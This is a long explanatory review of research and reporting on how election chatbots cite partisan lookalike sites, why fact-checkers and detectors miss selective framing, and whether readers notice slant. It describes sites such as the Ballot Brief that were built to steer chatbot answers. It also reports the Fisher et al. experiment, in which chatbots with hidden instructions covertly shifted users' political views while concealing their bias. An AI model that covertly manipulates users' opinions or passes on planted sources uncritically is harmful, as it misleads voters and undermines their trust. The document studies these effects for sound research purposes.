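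NewsGuard's analysts tested how often chatbots cite partisan news sites and published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan.

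The total works out at 24 answers per chatbot, and the published percentages convert to whole answers:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

Most neighbouring chatbots in the ranking differ by only a few answers, so the order is not reliable, although the difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real. The overall rate also can't be applied to election questions in general, because the analysts chose questions that involved these twelve sites. A voter who asks about a race that the sites don't cover would not see those sites.

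Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These shares add up to the overall 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so the imbalance may reflect what was available to cite rather than a preference in the models.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It also has its own chatbot, whose answers it advertises as unaffected by sites posing as local news. This interest gives more reason for caution about how the company chose the questions and sites than about its count of missing disclosures, which anyone with the answers could check.

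Reporters with no such product found the same thing in other tests. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that ChatGPT cited a network of these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), notes that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR collected. NPR could not find out who runs the sites.

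When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan". It linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The statement may well be true, since it concerns only what the candidates have published. But a reader would probably mistakenly take the link for a local newspaper's judgment. Checking McCann's plan would not reveal the mistake, because the missing fact is about the source.

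Conservatives publish such sites too. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) examined the California Courier, which gives "transparency" as its mission but does not disclose its owners. According to Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, a conservative named Ben Torres Ezrick built one of the most frequently cited sites of the 2026 campaign. He used AI to create the Ballot Brief, a reference site meant to influence chatbots' answers. In tests by the Washington Post, Copilot cited it in 75% of election answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round of tests it was often linking to the Ballot Brief as well.

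A single web page can be enough to influence an answer. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's state legislature, about whom chatbots had only basic information. Lloyd added a page of questions and answers to the campaign website, and the chatbots later connected Lloyd's personal history to the campaign's policy goals. This need not mislead anyone, and the answers probably became more useful. But if one page can do this, a rival who publishes nothing will seem to have less to offer.

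The same weakness can spread plain falsehoods. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* recounts that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims. Most of the false stories in NPR's test had had weeks or months to attract corrections. A false story that appears during early voting may reach voters before anyone has published a correction that a chatbot could find.

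None of these tests compared an answer's wording with that of the page it cited, or with what the same chatbot would have written without that page. A chatbot can take a date from a partisan site and still describe both candidates fairly. In the browser study by Xia and colleagues, AI summaries of slanted articles were mostly less slanted than the originals, which gives some reason to expect this. But toning down the adjectives would not help much with the Kalamazoo Beacon, because its slant lies in writing about only one candidate.

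### The credibility of cited sources

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, examined a wider range of sources. They gave four assistants with web search on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They then checked the websites each answer cited, mainly against ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for factual reliability.

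| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per answer | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

Few of the sources were bad, but an assistant that cites 14 or 20 at a time has many chances to include a bad one. As a result, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited a disinformation site in about one answer in seven. The worst subjects were climate change and the war in Ukraine. The four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources on the war, roughly three-quarters of them with ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Some of the citations may have been harmless, since an answer can link to a false story to refute it.

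The researchers also wrote some prompts as a "fact-checker" who wanted to verify a claim and others as a "claim believer" who wanted to confirm it. The believers got only slightly worse sources. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, and GPT-5's share of credible ones fell from 72.8% to 69.9%. Perplexity's results hardly changed. The margins of error overlap in each case, so the study offers little evidence that a believer's wording leads a chatbot to worse pages. The wording could still affect the answer the chatbot writes from those pages, which these figures don't measure.

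When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% when it did not. But judging from the published averages, it reasoned for only about a tenth of the answers, and those may have concerned easier claims. The study dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

Election questions are likely to be harder than these figures suggest. Every claim in the study had a fact-check online, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited a fact-checking site in 89% of their answers. Vykopal and colleagues also excluded unrated websites. The Alaska Independent, a partisan publication that Novaknown mentions, registered its web address in May 2026, five months before the midterms. Such a new site would probably have been unrated, so the study would have excluded it. The ratings measure factual reliability, but an outlet can report facts accurately while covering only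 those that suit one side.

Chatbots may cite poor sources partly because better ones block crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* reports a consultancy's study of crawler access to more than 150 websites. Sites with a very low accuracy rating were about 90% accessible, and sites with a high rating about 50%. Publishers have good commercial reasons to block AI companies, but each one that does leaves partisan sites with less competition. The study measured access but not chatbots' answers, so the size of the effect on answers is unknown.

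A good source may not support the sentence that links to it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whose work NPR cites, found that the linked pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of those claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabrications. Forum AI found frequent errors in its test of election answers, and The Star quotes its conclusion that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were among the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

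## Why fact-checking and automatic detectors miss it

*Claim-level checking* means testing each statement in a text separately for truth or support. Many automatic checkers work this way, and so does an editor who goes through a chatbot's answer line by line. This method is good for finding false statements, but it does not examine what a reader will conclude from all the statements together.

### Checking one statement at a time

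Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe the usual procedure. A language model splits the text into short statements that each make a single claim. The checker looks for evidence on each statement and labels it supported or unsupported, then combines the labels into an overall result, such as:

score = supported statements / all statements

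The campaign's minimum-wage summary contains about eight statements, and a checker with the state's figures would find support for all of them. The summary would score 8/8, no worse than the neutral summary's 6/6, even though it obscures the missing exemption for small employers.

In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) trace this kind of failure to an assumption that a claim's truth depends only on what it states. A checker who tests only what is stated has no reason to look up a fact that was left out. In the early voting example, the sentence about the four lost days leads a checker to verify the number of days but not the number of hours. Checkers miss implied conclusions for a similar reason. Trump's poverty chart did not state that either president's policies had changed the poverty rate, so checkers had no causal claim to test. With loaded wording, a checker can confirm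 that prices would rise by 2%, but the "only" in "only about 2%" is neither true nor false.

Human fact-checkers can account for omissions. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rates a statement "half true" if it is partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. Automatic systems struggle with this category, so Tang and colleagues built TRACER, an addition to such systems that gathers evidence, infers what a claim is meant to suggest, and estimates how much the omitted facts matter. TRACER raised existing systems' F1 score on half-true claims by up to 16 points out of 100. F1 combines the share of a system's "half true" labels that are correct with the share of half-true claims it finds.

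TRACER can use a missing fact only if the search finds it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models need someone to select the relevant background for them, even when they can reason and search the web.

Testing a model with direct factual questions can also miss a misleading story. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false Facebook posts about arson in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models kept saying that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording about arrests still led the models to make this claim with the number kept at 24. A test of the number alone would miss the word "arrested", which a full check of the answer might catch.

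### True statements in a misleading order

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of order with a benchmark called MontageLie. GPT-4o-mini split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and rewrote them as smooth stories. In the paper's example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The shuffled version puts Amy's outing with John first, so the outing seems to have provoked Mike's violence. Two annotators checked 200 of the shuffled stories and found that nearly all kept the original events but changed the meaning.

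FactScore, a claim-level checker, had an AUC of 50.5%, so it could tell the true summaries from the shuffled ones about as well as a coin toss. GPT-4o-mini did better when it read each text as a whole, but still reached only 64.2%. The researchers then built a checker that also scores the order of events:

score = α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*

*E* is the share of events that the source supports, *D* is the share of descriptive facts that it supports, and α is the share of statements that are events. *O* is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose every statement in a text is true, three-quarters of the statements are events, and a third of the event pairs are in the wrong order. The text scores 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.75, but an ordinary checker would give it 1.

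The new checker reached 65.3%, barely more than GPT-4o-mini did when it read the whole text. It would not help with the minimum-wage summary either. The summary's statements describe effects of a policy and have no order in time, so α is zero and the summary still scores 1.

The models in this test are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The shuffled stories are also easier to refute in principle than most selective distortion. A story that places the outing before the violence makes a false claim about time, which a checker could extract and test, but putting the higher wages before the lost jobs makes no such claim.

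### Asking a model whether a text misleads

A developer could skip the splitting and ask a capable model whether the text as a whole would mislead someone. *FACTWASH* (2026) did this with notes that AI systems save for later use. Rewriting such notes can turn hearsay into stated fact, as when "a colleague heard that the office may close" becomes "the office is closing" (an invented example). The model and a human labeller both judged whether the note would mislead a later reader.

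On real notes, the model was nearly always right when it flagged one, but it missed 14 of the 20 notes that the human had flagged. Its explanations suggest that it often passed a note because the "core fact" had survived, so it was still checking the claim when the question was about the impression. A larger model missed fewer notes, but it still missed some. The test used one wording of the question, and 20 notes are too few for a precise error rate.

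Models can also flag too many accurate claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini score how misleading claims were and compared the scores with 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts. At one threshold, the model flagged 92% of the false or mostly false claims, but also 48% of the true or mostly true ones. If those rates held for chatbot answers and one answer in ten was misleading, the model would correctly flag 92 out of 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 430. Some of the flags on "mostly true" claims may be fair, since PolitiFact uses that label for accurate statements that need clarification.

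Several newer detectors give the model a fuller account to compare with the text:

- *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares what readers would conclude from a news preview, meaning a headline and its image, with what the whole article supports. The open models it tested often failed to make this comparison. After training on it, a model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat one with 235 billion.
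- *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares an article with other coverage of the same event and has a model infer why the article left something out.
- *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write out the missing fact, so that the detector can use its content as well as the knowledge that something is missing.

All three depend on a fuller account, which may not exist for a US House race that only a partisan site has covered.

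### What five models recovered in the RCMN benchmark

Yi tested how much of the problem models can detect without evidence. Five models received each of the 2,216 fact-checked messages, along with who made the claim, when and where, and a short description of the context, but not the fact-check, the other evidence or any images. The models had to state what a reader would probably conclude and choose one of the six misleading mechanisms or "not misleading". The table gives the share of reader conclusions that fully matched the reference answer and the F1 score (0 to 1) for each mechanism.

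| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader's conclusion fully matched** | 97% | 91% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Exaggeration | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Fabrication | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Unsupported inference | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Miscontextualisation | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
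| Omission | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Misattribution | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Not misleading | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| **Average F1** | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The models were much better at stating the reader's conclusion than at identifying how the message misled, partly because the context often made the conclusion obvious. In Yi's sample item, Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia, posts that credit card debt has passed $1 trillion for the first time. The context adds that Justice was criticising Biden's economic policies and connected the figure to "Bidenomics", so a model hardly needs to infer that readers will blame Biden. A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a note explaining its purpose.

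Omission was hard for every model to detect, but misattribution was harder. Both depend on facts outside the message, whereas exaggeration more often shows in the wording. Without evidence, a model can detect omission or misattribution only if it learned the relevant facts in training, so the low omission scores don't predict how well a model with a good search tool would detect omissions.

The low scores for "not misleading" partly reflect how few messages belong in that category, only 63 of 2,216. A model that recognised all 63 but wrongly gave that label to 5% of the others would score only 0.54. The benchmark can't measure how often models would raise false alarms on ordinary text. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped to prepare the reference answers, which may have raised its scores, though Claude Fable 5 still scored higher on every mechanism.

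### Detectors trained on labelled examples

In 2024, Wang and colleagues built the Frame Element-based Model, an early detector for framing. ChatGPT extracts from each article the four parts of a frame that Entman describes. A smaller language model, BERT, converts the article and each part into numbers, and a classifier combines them to label the article as information or misinformation. On articles about New Zealand's Three Waters reform, the detector was 86.5% accurate with the text alone, 92.8% with the four parts alone and 98.6% with both. The definition of the problem and the moral judgment contributed the most of the four parts in nearly every test.

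These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work on real articles. The "information" articles came from news outlets, while ChatGPT wrote all the "misinformation" by reframing them, and experts checked only 20% of the rewrites. The classifier could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. One sample rewrite begins with "Oh, boy!", an unusual opening for a news report. A fairer test would include neutral rewrites by ChatGPT in the "information" group, so that style alone could not separate the two.

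*DariMis* (Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,224 real YouTube videos in Dari, the main official language of Afghanistan. Annotators labelled each video true, misinformation or partly true. They labelled 60% of the videos partly true, meaning that these had accurate elements but also a misleading context, selective omission or exaggerated framing. A small language model correctly predicted the labels of 76.6% of the test videos from their titles and descriptions.

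Of the classifier's 326 errors, 312 (96%) confused partly true videos with one of the other two groups, and only 14 confused true videos with misinformation. Much of this imbalance is expected because most of the videos were partly true. A classifier that assigned labels at random in the same proportions would make about 86% of its errors by confusing partly true videos with another group.

According to Baktash and colleagues, the human annotators also disagreed most at the boundaries where the classifier failed, though the paper gives only an overall agreement score, a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The paper describes this as agreement on about 70% of videos, but kappa already subtracts chance agreement, so with these proportions of labels the actual rate would be nearer 84%. Annotators would still disagree on about one video in six, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn some of that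 disagreement.

The classifier identified 83% of the partly true videos, but it also labelled about a third of the true ones partly true. Baktash and colleagues found that it tended to mistake emotional language for a sign of misinformation. They attribute many of the other errors to framing, because judging framing requires outside knowledge and a comparison between claims.

### Vaccine stories that fact-checkers did not flag

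The best evidence that this gap matters in practice comes from a 2024 study in *Science*. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how Facebook links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. They compared links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still suggested the vaccine was harmful.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how they did it. In randomised experiments, thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damaged people's health. The researchers used these results and a language-processing model to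 predict the effect of 13,206 links from the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with Facebook's count of views. In simplified form:

effect per user = sum of (views of each link × predicted effect of one view) / number of users

According to CIDRAP's *Study*, the flagged links had 8.7 million views among about 233 million US users. Seeing false claims lowered people's intention to vaccinate by about 1.5 percentage points. At roughly 0.04 views per user, that is an effect of about 0.06 points per user, close to the published 0.05. The published figure for unflagged vaccine-sceptical links was 2.28 points, 46 times the figure for flagged links.

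Flagged links were more persuasive per view, so unflagged links had a larger total effect because more people saw them. The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The story would have passed a check of its individual claims, and it said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably saw only the headline.

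However, the 46-fold difference is between unflagged and flagged links, not between misleading truths and lies. The unflagged group also includes fair reports of real safety concerns, and perhaps some false stories that fact-checkers never examined. The study predicted changes in intentions and did not measure false beliefs or actual vaccinations. Fact-checking may even have widened the difference. Platforms often remove false content quickly, as Walsh points out in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, and the flagged links might otherwise have reached many more people.

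No comparable estimate exists for chatbots, whose answers are private and vary from user to user. Still, the Facebook result suggests that counting false statements is a poor way to measure total harm when accurate but misleading material reaches far more people.

### Errors that ordinary checking can catch

A fabrication that helps one party can still be checked against the facts. If a chatbot claims that the invented law halves early voting hours, a checker needs only the old and new totals to refute it. The test results mostly fit this. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 92% of false or mostly false claims, and four of Yi's five models identified fabrication better than omission.

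Colourful wording does not necessarily stop a checker from refuting a false claim either. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026), a model restated 191,817 factual claims in five styles, including emotional and sensationalist ones, and a second model judged that about 92% of the restatements kept the original assertion. A checker can test "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas" in the same way as a breathless version about a blues legend from a vibrant city. Such wording may still affect whether readers believe a false claim.

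De Lima and colleagues left out moral and political frames because these usually add implications or consequences to a claim. Ideological framing often works through such additions, which claim-level checking tends to miss. The argument that framing defeats fact-checking is therefore stronger for selective distortion than for plain error. Causal claims can be stated or only implied. A checker can test "Turnout fell because of the law", but "The law passed in March. Turnout fell in November" leaves readers to draw the same conclusion themselves.

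## Whether readers notice the framing

When fact-checkers and automatic detectors miss a misleading answer, only the reader can still catch it. Many readers notice political slant, especially when they can compare two answers. But when researchers gave people a chatbot with strong hidden instructions to take a side, nearly half did not recognise it as biased. People can also start to see bias in a chatbot whose instructions have not changed.

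### The signs people look for

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, almost all living in Germany or Switzerland, about their experience of hallucinations, using ChatGPT as the example. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, and 58% of this group named poor content as the main sign. Another 5% relied on intuition or common sense. One participant said the answers "contradicted common sense", and another called them "inconsistent or simply wrong".

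People can report only the errors they noticed, so the survey can't show how many they missed. About 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. One participant seems to have learned about the problem from the survey and was alarmed, having had "a lot of texts summarized".

The signs people named in the survey do little to help readers notice selective distortion. The campaign's minimum-wage summary, for example, is fluent and consistent, so it would seem wrong only to a reader who already knew that small employers get no exemption. An answer that agrees with the reader's politics is probably even harder to question, because the reader's common sense includes the beliefs the answer supports. The survey did not ask about political slant, so this is an inference from the signs people named.

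Good writing can also make people less suspicious. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they were accurate. People also trusted answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, until they checked the references. In an industry survey that the paper cites, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI answers.

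### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether people recognise a slanted chatbot while using it. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and told them only that they would be working with AI language models. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Hidden instructions made it respond as "a radical right US Republican", "a radical left US Democrat" or a neutral citizen, and each participant used only one version. The instructions also banned words such as "conservative" and "liberal" that could give the bias away.

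In one task, participants chatted with the model to learn about two little-known political topics, and rated their support for each before and after. One was a topic that conservatives tend to favour, either covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, or a foreign policy in which the US acts alone. The other was a topic that liberals tend to favour, either more zoning for multifamily housing or the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking.

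Most people used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

Compared with the neutral version, the liberal and conservative chatbots each reduced support for the opposing side's topics in both parties. The conservative chatbot also raised Democrats' support for the conservative topics. The liberal chatbot did not raise support for the liberal topics further, apparently because the neutral one had already raised it.

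One published conversation shows how this could happen without an obvious argument. A Republican who was inclined to support multifamily zoning asked the conservative chatbot about it. The chatbot agreed that such zoning can give renters more options, but each time it added that "some" or "opponents" worry about traffic, overcrowding, property values or the character of the neighbourhood. The participant thanked it for raising points they had not considered and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing. The chatbot did not give a similar list of arguments in favour, but a fact-checker would have had little to correct, because real opponents do make these objections.

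In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
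|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the chatbot's direction. Four differed significantly from the changes people made with the neutral chatbot: both education figures, veterans for Democrats, and public safety for Republicans.

### How many people recognised the bias

After both tasks, the researchers asked participants whether the models had been "biased in any way". Among those who had used a slanted chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", and the rate was the same in both parties.

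The 54% figure is evidence that users recognised the slant only if a smaller share of the neutral chatbot's users called it biased. The paper does not state that share, but its published counts imply it. Of the 299 participants, 195 judged their chatbot correctly, and 101 of these had used a slanted one. The other 94 must have been among the 111 people with the neutral chatbot, which leaves 17 who wrongly called it biased.

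| | Called it biased | Called it unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted chatbot (188 people) | 101 (54%) | 87 (46%) |
| Neutral chatbot (111 people) | 17 (15%) | 94 (85%) |

The participants could therefore tell the difference to some extent. If half of all chatbots were slanted like this and half were neutral, people who judged them at these rates would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But about a third of the chatbots they judged unbiased would be slanted.

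People would probably notice bias less often in an ordinary chatbot, because few chatbots lean as strongly as a "radical" of either party. The wording of the question may also have inflated the 54%, because it prompted people to think about bias they might not have considered during the chat, and some who answered yes might have had a different kind of bias in mind. The paper gives the rate by party but not by whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics, which would show whether people overlook bias in their own favour. Some conversations suggest that they do, since participants were generally comfortable with a chatbot that shared their politics, while some of those with an opposing one argued with it.

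### Whether recognising the bias helped

Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias reduced its influence. For the opinion task, they estimated:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*L* + β₂*C* + β₃*D* + ε

*Y* is the change in a person's opinion, where a positive number means a shift to the right. *L* is 1 for people who used the liberal chatbot, *C* is 1 for people who used the conservative chatbot, and each is 0 for everyone else. *D* is 1 for people who judged the chatbot's bias correctly, and ε is random variation. None of the estimates of β₃ was significant.

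This equation could easily miss a protective effect. β₃ measures whether people who recognised the bias moved further right or left overall, but a protective effect would mean that they moved less in either direction. Suppose recognition halved the influence of both chatbots. People who recognised the liberal chatbot's bias would end up to the right of those who did not, and people who recognised the conservative chatbot's bias would end up to the left. The two differences would largely cancel out and leave β₃ near zero. A better test would estimate the effect of recognition separately for each chatbot.

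The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the comparison. They chose the sample size to detect the chatbots' overall influence, so it may be too small to detect a difference between people who recognised the bias and people who did not. They also could not randomly assign people to recognise it. Republicans who judged their chatbot correctly were about five years younger on average than those who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect how easily people change their minds.

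The paper's more hopeful result, that people who know more about AI may be harder to influence, comes from the same kind of equation. The clearest evidence is an estimate of −0.79 for Democrats on the conservative topics. But this means that Democrats who said they knew a lot about AI moved further left than other Democrats whichever chatbot they used, so it doesn't show that they resisted the slanted chatbots.

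### Different themes, similar techniques

The budget conversations suggest why people find slant hard to recognise. The researchers had GPT-4 label each conversation for persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority, and for the themes the chatbot stressed. The three versions of the chatbot differed significantly in their themes (p ≤ 0.001) but not in their techniques (p = 0.07). The conservative chatbot talked about "the safety of our citizens" and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about a "more equitable society" and help for vulnerable residents.

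A reader looking for manipulative techniques would find much the same ones in all three versions, including the neutral one. To recognise the slant, the reader has to notice which considerations the chatbot keeps returning to and which it rarely mentions.

These two results are weaker evidence than they seem. A p-value of 0.07 is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to establish that the techniques were the same. The researchers also instructed the slanted chatbots to favour particular services, and a chatbot arguing for more police funding will naturally talk about safety. Finally, the researchers checked 5% of the labels and found about 95% of those reasonable, but they did not look for techniques that GPT-4 had missed.

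### Answers side by side

For a much larger study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models to questions on 30 prominent political topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 judgments of political slant, about 18 each, in head-to-head comparisons that left out the models' names.

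*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents rated nearly all the models studied as leaning left. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. They saw the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. On average, they rated the models from Google and DeepSeek as close to neutral.

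*AI's Political Architecture*, which Hall published in the newsletter Free Systems, describes a later round of the study with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five major models, and respondents as a whole rated Grok the furthest left. This seems to conflict with Forum AI's finding that Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right. Both results could be right, because the two tests used different questions and judges, and xAI has changed Grok's instructions repeatedly. A chatbot's perceived slant depends on its version, the questions asked and who reads the answers.

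On the death penalty question, respondents judged an answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba to be left-leaning. The answer argued for abolition because abolition "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable, and it did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Respondents judged an answer from Google's Gemini, which set out strong arguments on both sides, to be neutral, and they rated a third answer, from Amazon's Nova, as fairly right-leaning.

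A respondent can see slant in the Alibaba answer without finding a false statement in it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose topics that mostly depend on competing values and that facts can't settle, so they do not think respondents mistook accurate information for bias. For the same reason, the results can't show that the models misinformed anyone.

The study also casts some doubt on automatic measures of slant. When the researchers asked language models to predict whether people would see another model's answer as biased, the predictions were poor. Xia and colleagues used a language model to rate slant in the browser study, so readers might not notice the reduction in bias that the model measured.

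### The neutrality prompt

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a remedy: they told the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents saw less slant in these answers and rated them higher in quality. The perceived left lean fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted higher in quality than answers that favoured their own side.

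The instruction seems to have worked by making the models sound more ambivalent. Their answers more often contained words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and phrases such as "careful consideration". Such language fairly describes the disagreement over the death penalty, where people weigh the same facts differently. But a model could add it without changing which arguments it includes. The study measured how slanted the answers seemed, which could improve whether or not the arguments changed.

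An ambivalent answer to a factual question can mislead, as Claude's answer about voter fraud in Georgia did. Hall gives a more extreme example from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was up to each individual to decide. Readers may rate a wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. Hall told Harrison that even a model presented as simply stating the facts might strike people as biased, and that the team planned to study questions with clear answers.

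### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Fisher's participants often missed a slant that researchers had deliberately made extreme, while Westwood's respondents found one in models that nobody had told to take a side, most likely because they had something to compare each answer with. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, and a person who reads only the Alibaba answer has to remember deterrence to notice that it is missing. The gap is much easier to see beside an answer that discusses deterrence.

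The tasks also differed in their goals and questions. Westwood's respondents were looking for slant from the start, while Fisher's participants were trying to learn about a topic or plan a budget. "Should the death penalty be abolished?" can be answered by taking a side, but "What is multifamily zoning?" calls for a description, so any slant has to come from what the model includes or leaves out.

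The studies also measured different things: Fisher's 54% is a share of individuals, while Westwood's result is an average of many judgments. Westwood collected 180,126 judgments of 24 models, or about 7,500 per model. If 55% of the judgments of a model placed it on the left and 45% on the right, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, but a single reader's judgment would be only slightly more reliable than chance. Combined judgments can therefore reveal a slant that individual readers often miss.

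These explanations fit the results, but neither study tested them. Researchers could test them directly by showing some people an answer alone and others the same answer beside one that favours the other side, then asking both groups the same question about bias.

### A news article rewritten by AI

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing framing by itself. ChatGPT and Grok rewrote a news article about local officials preparing for disasters with less help from FEMA, the US federal disaster agency. The rewrites had either a neutral or an emotional tone, and either presented several perspectives or promoted one and left out opposing views. Each of the four versions went to 45 American readers, another 45 read the original, and all of them rated what they had read from 1 to 7.

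| Version | Biased | Arguments imbalanced | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 5.00 | 5.33 | 5.38 |
| Neutral tone, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral tone, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.42 | 5.20 |
| Emotional tone, balanced | 5.36 | 5.53 | 5.44 |
| Emotional tone, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Readers of the neutral version that left out opposing views rated its arguments only 0.15 points more imbalanced than readers of the neutral, balanced version rated theirs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The emotional versions made readers angrier, more anxious and more disgusted, but readers did not reliably find them more biased.

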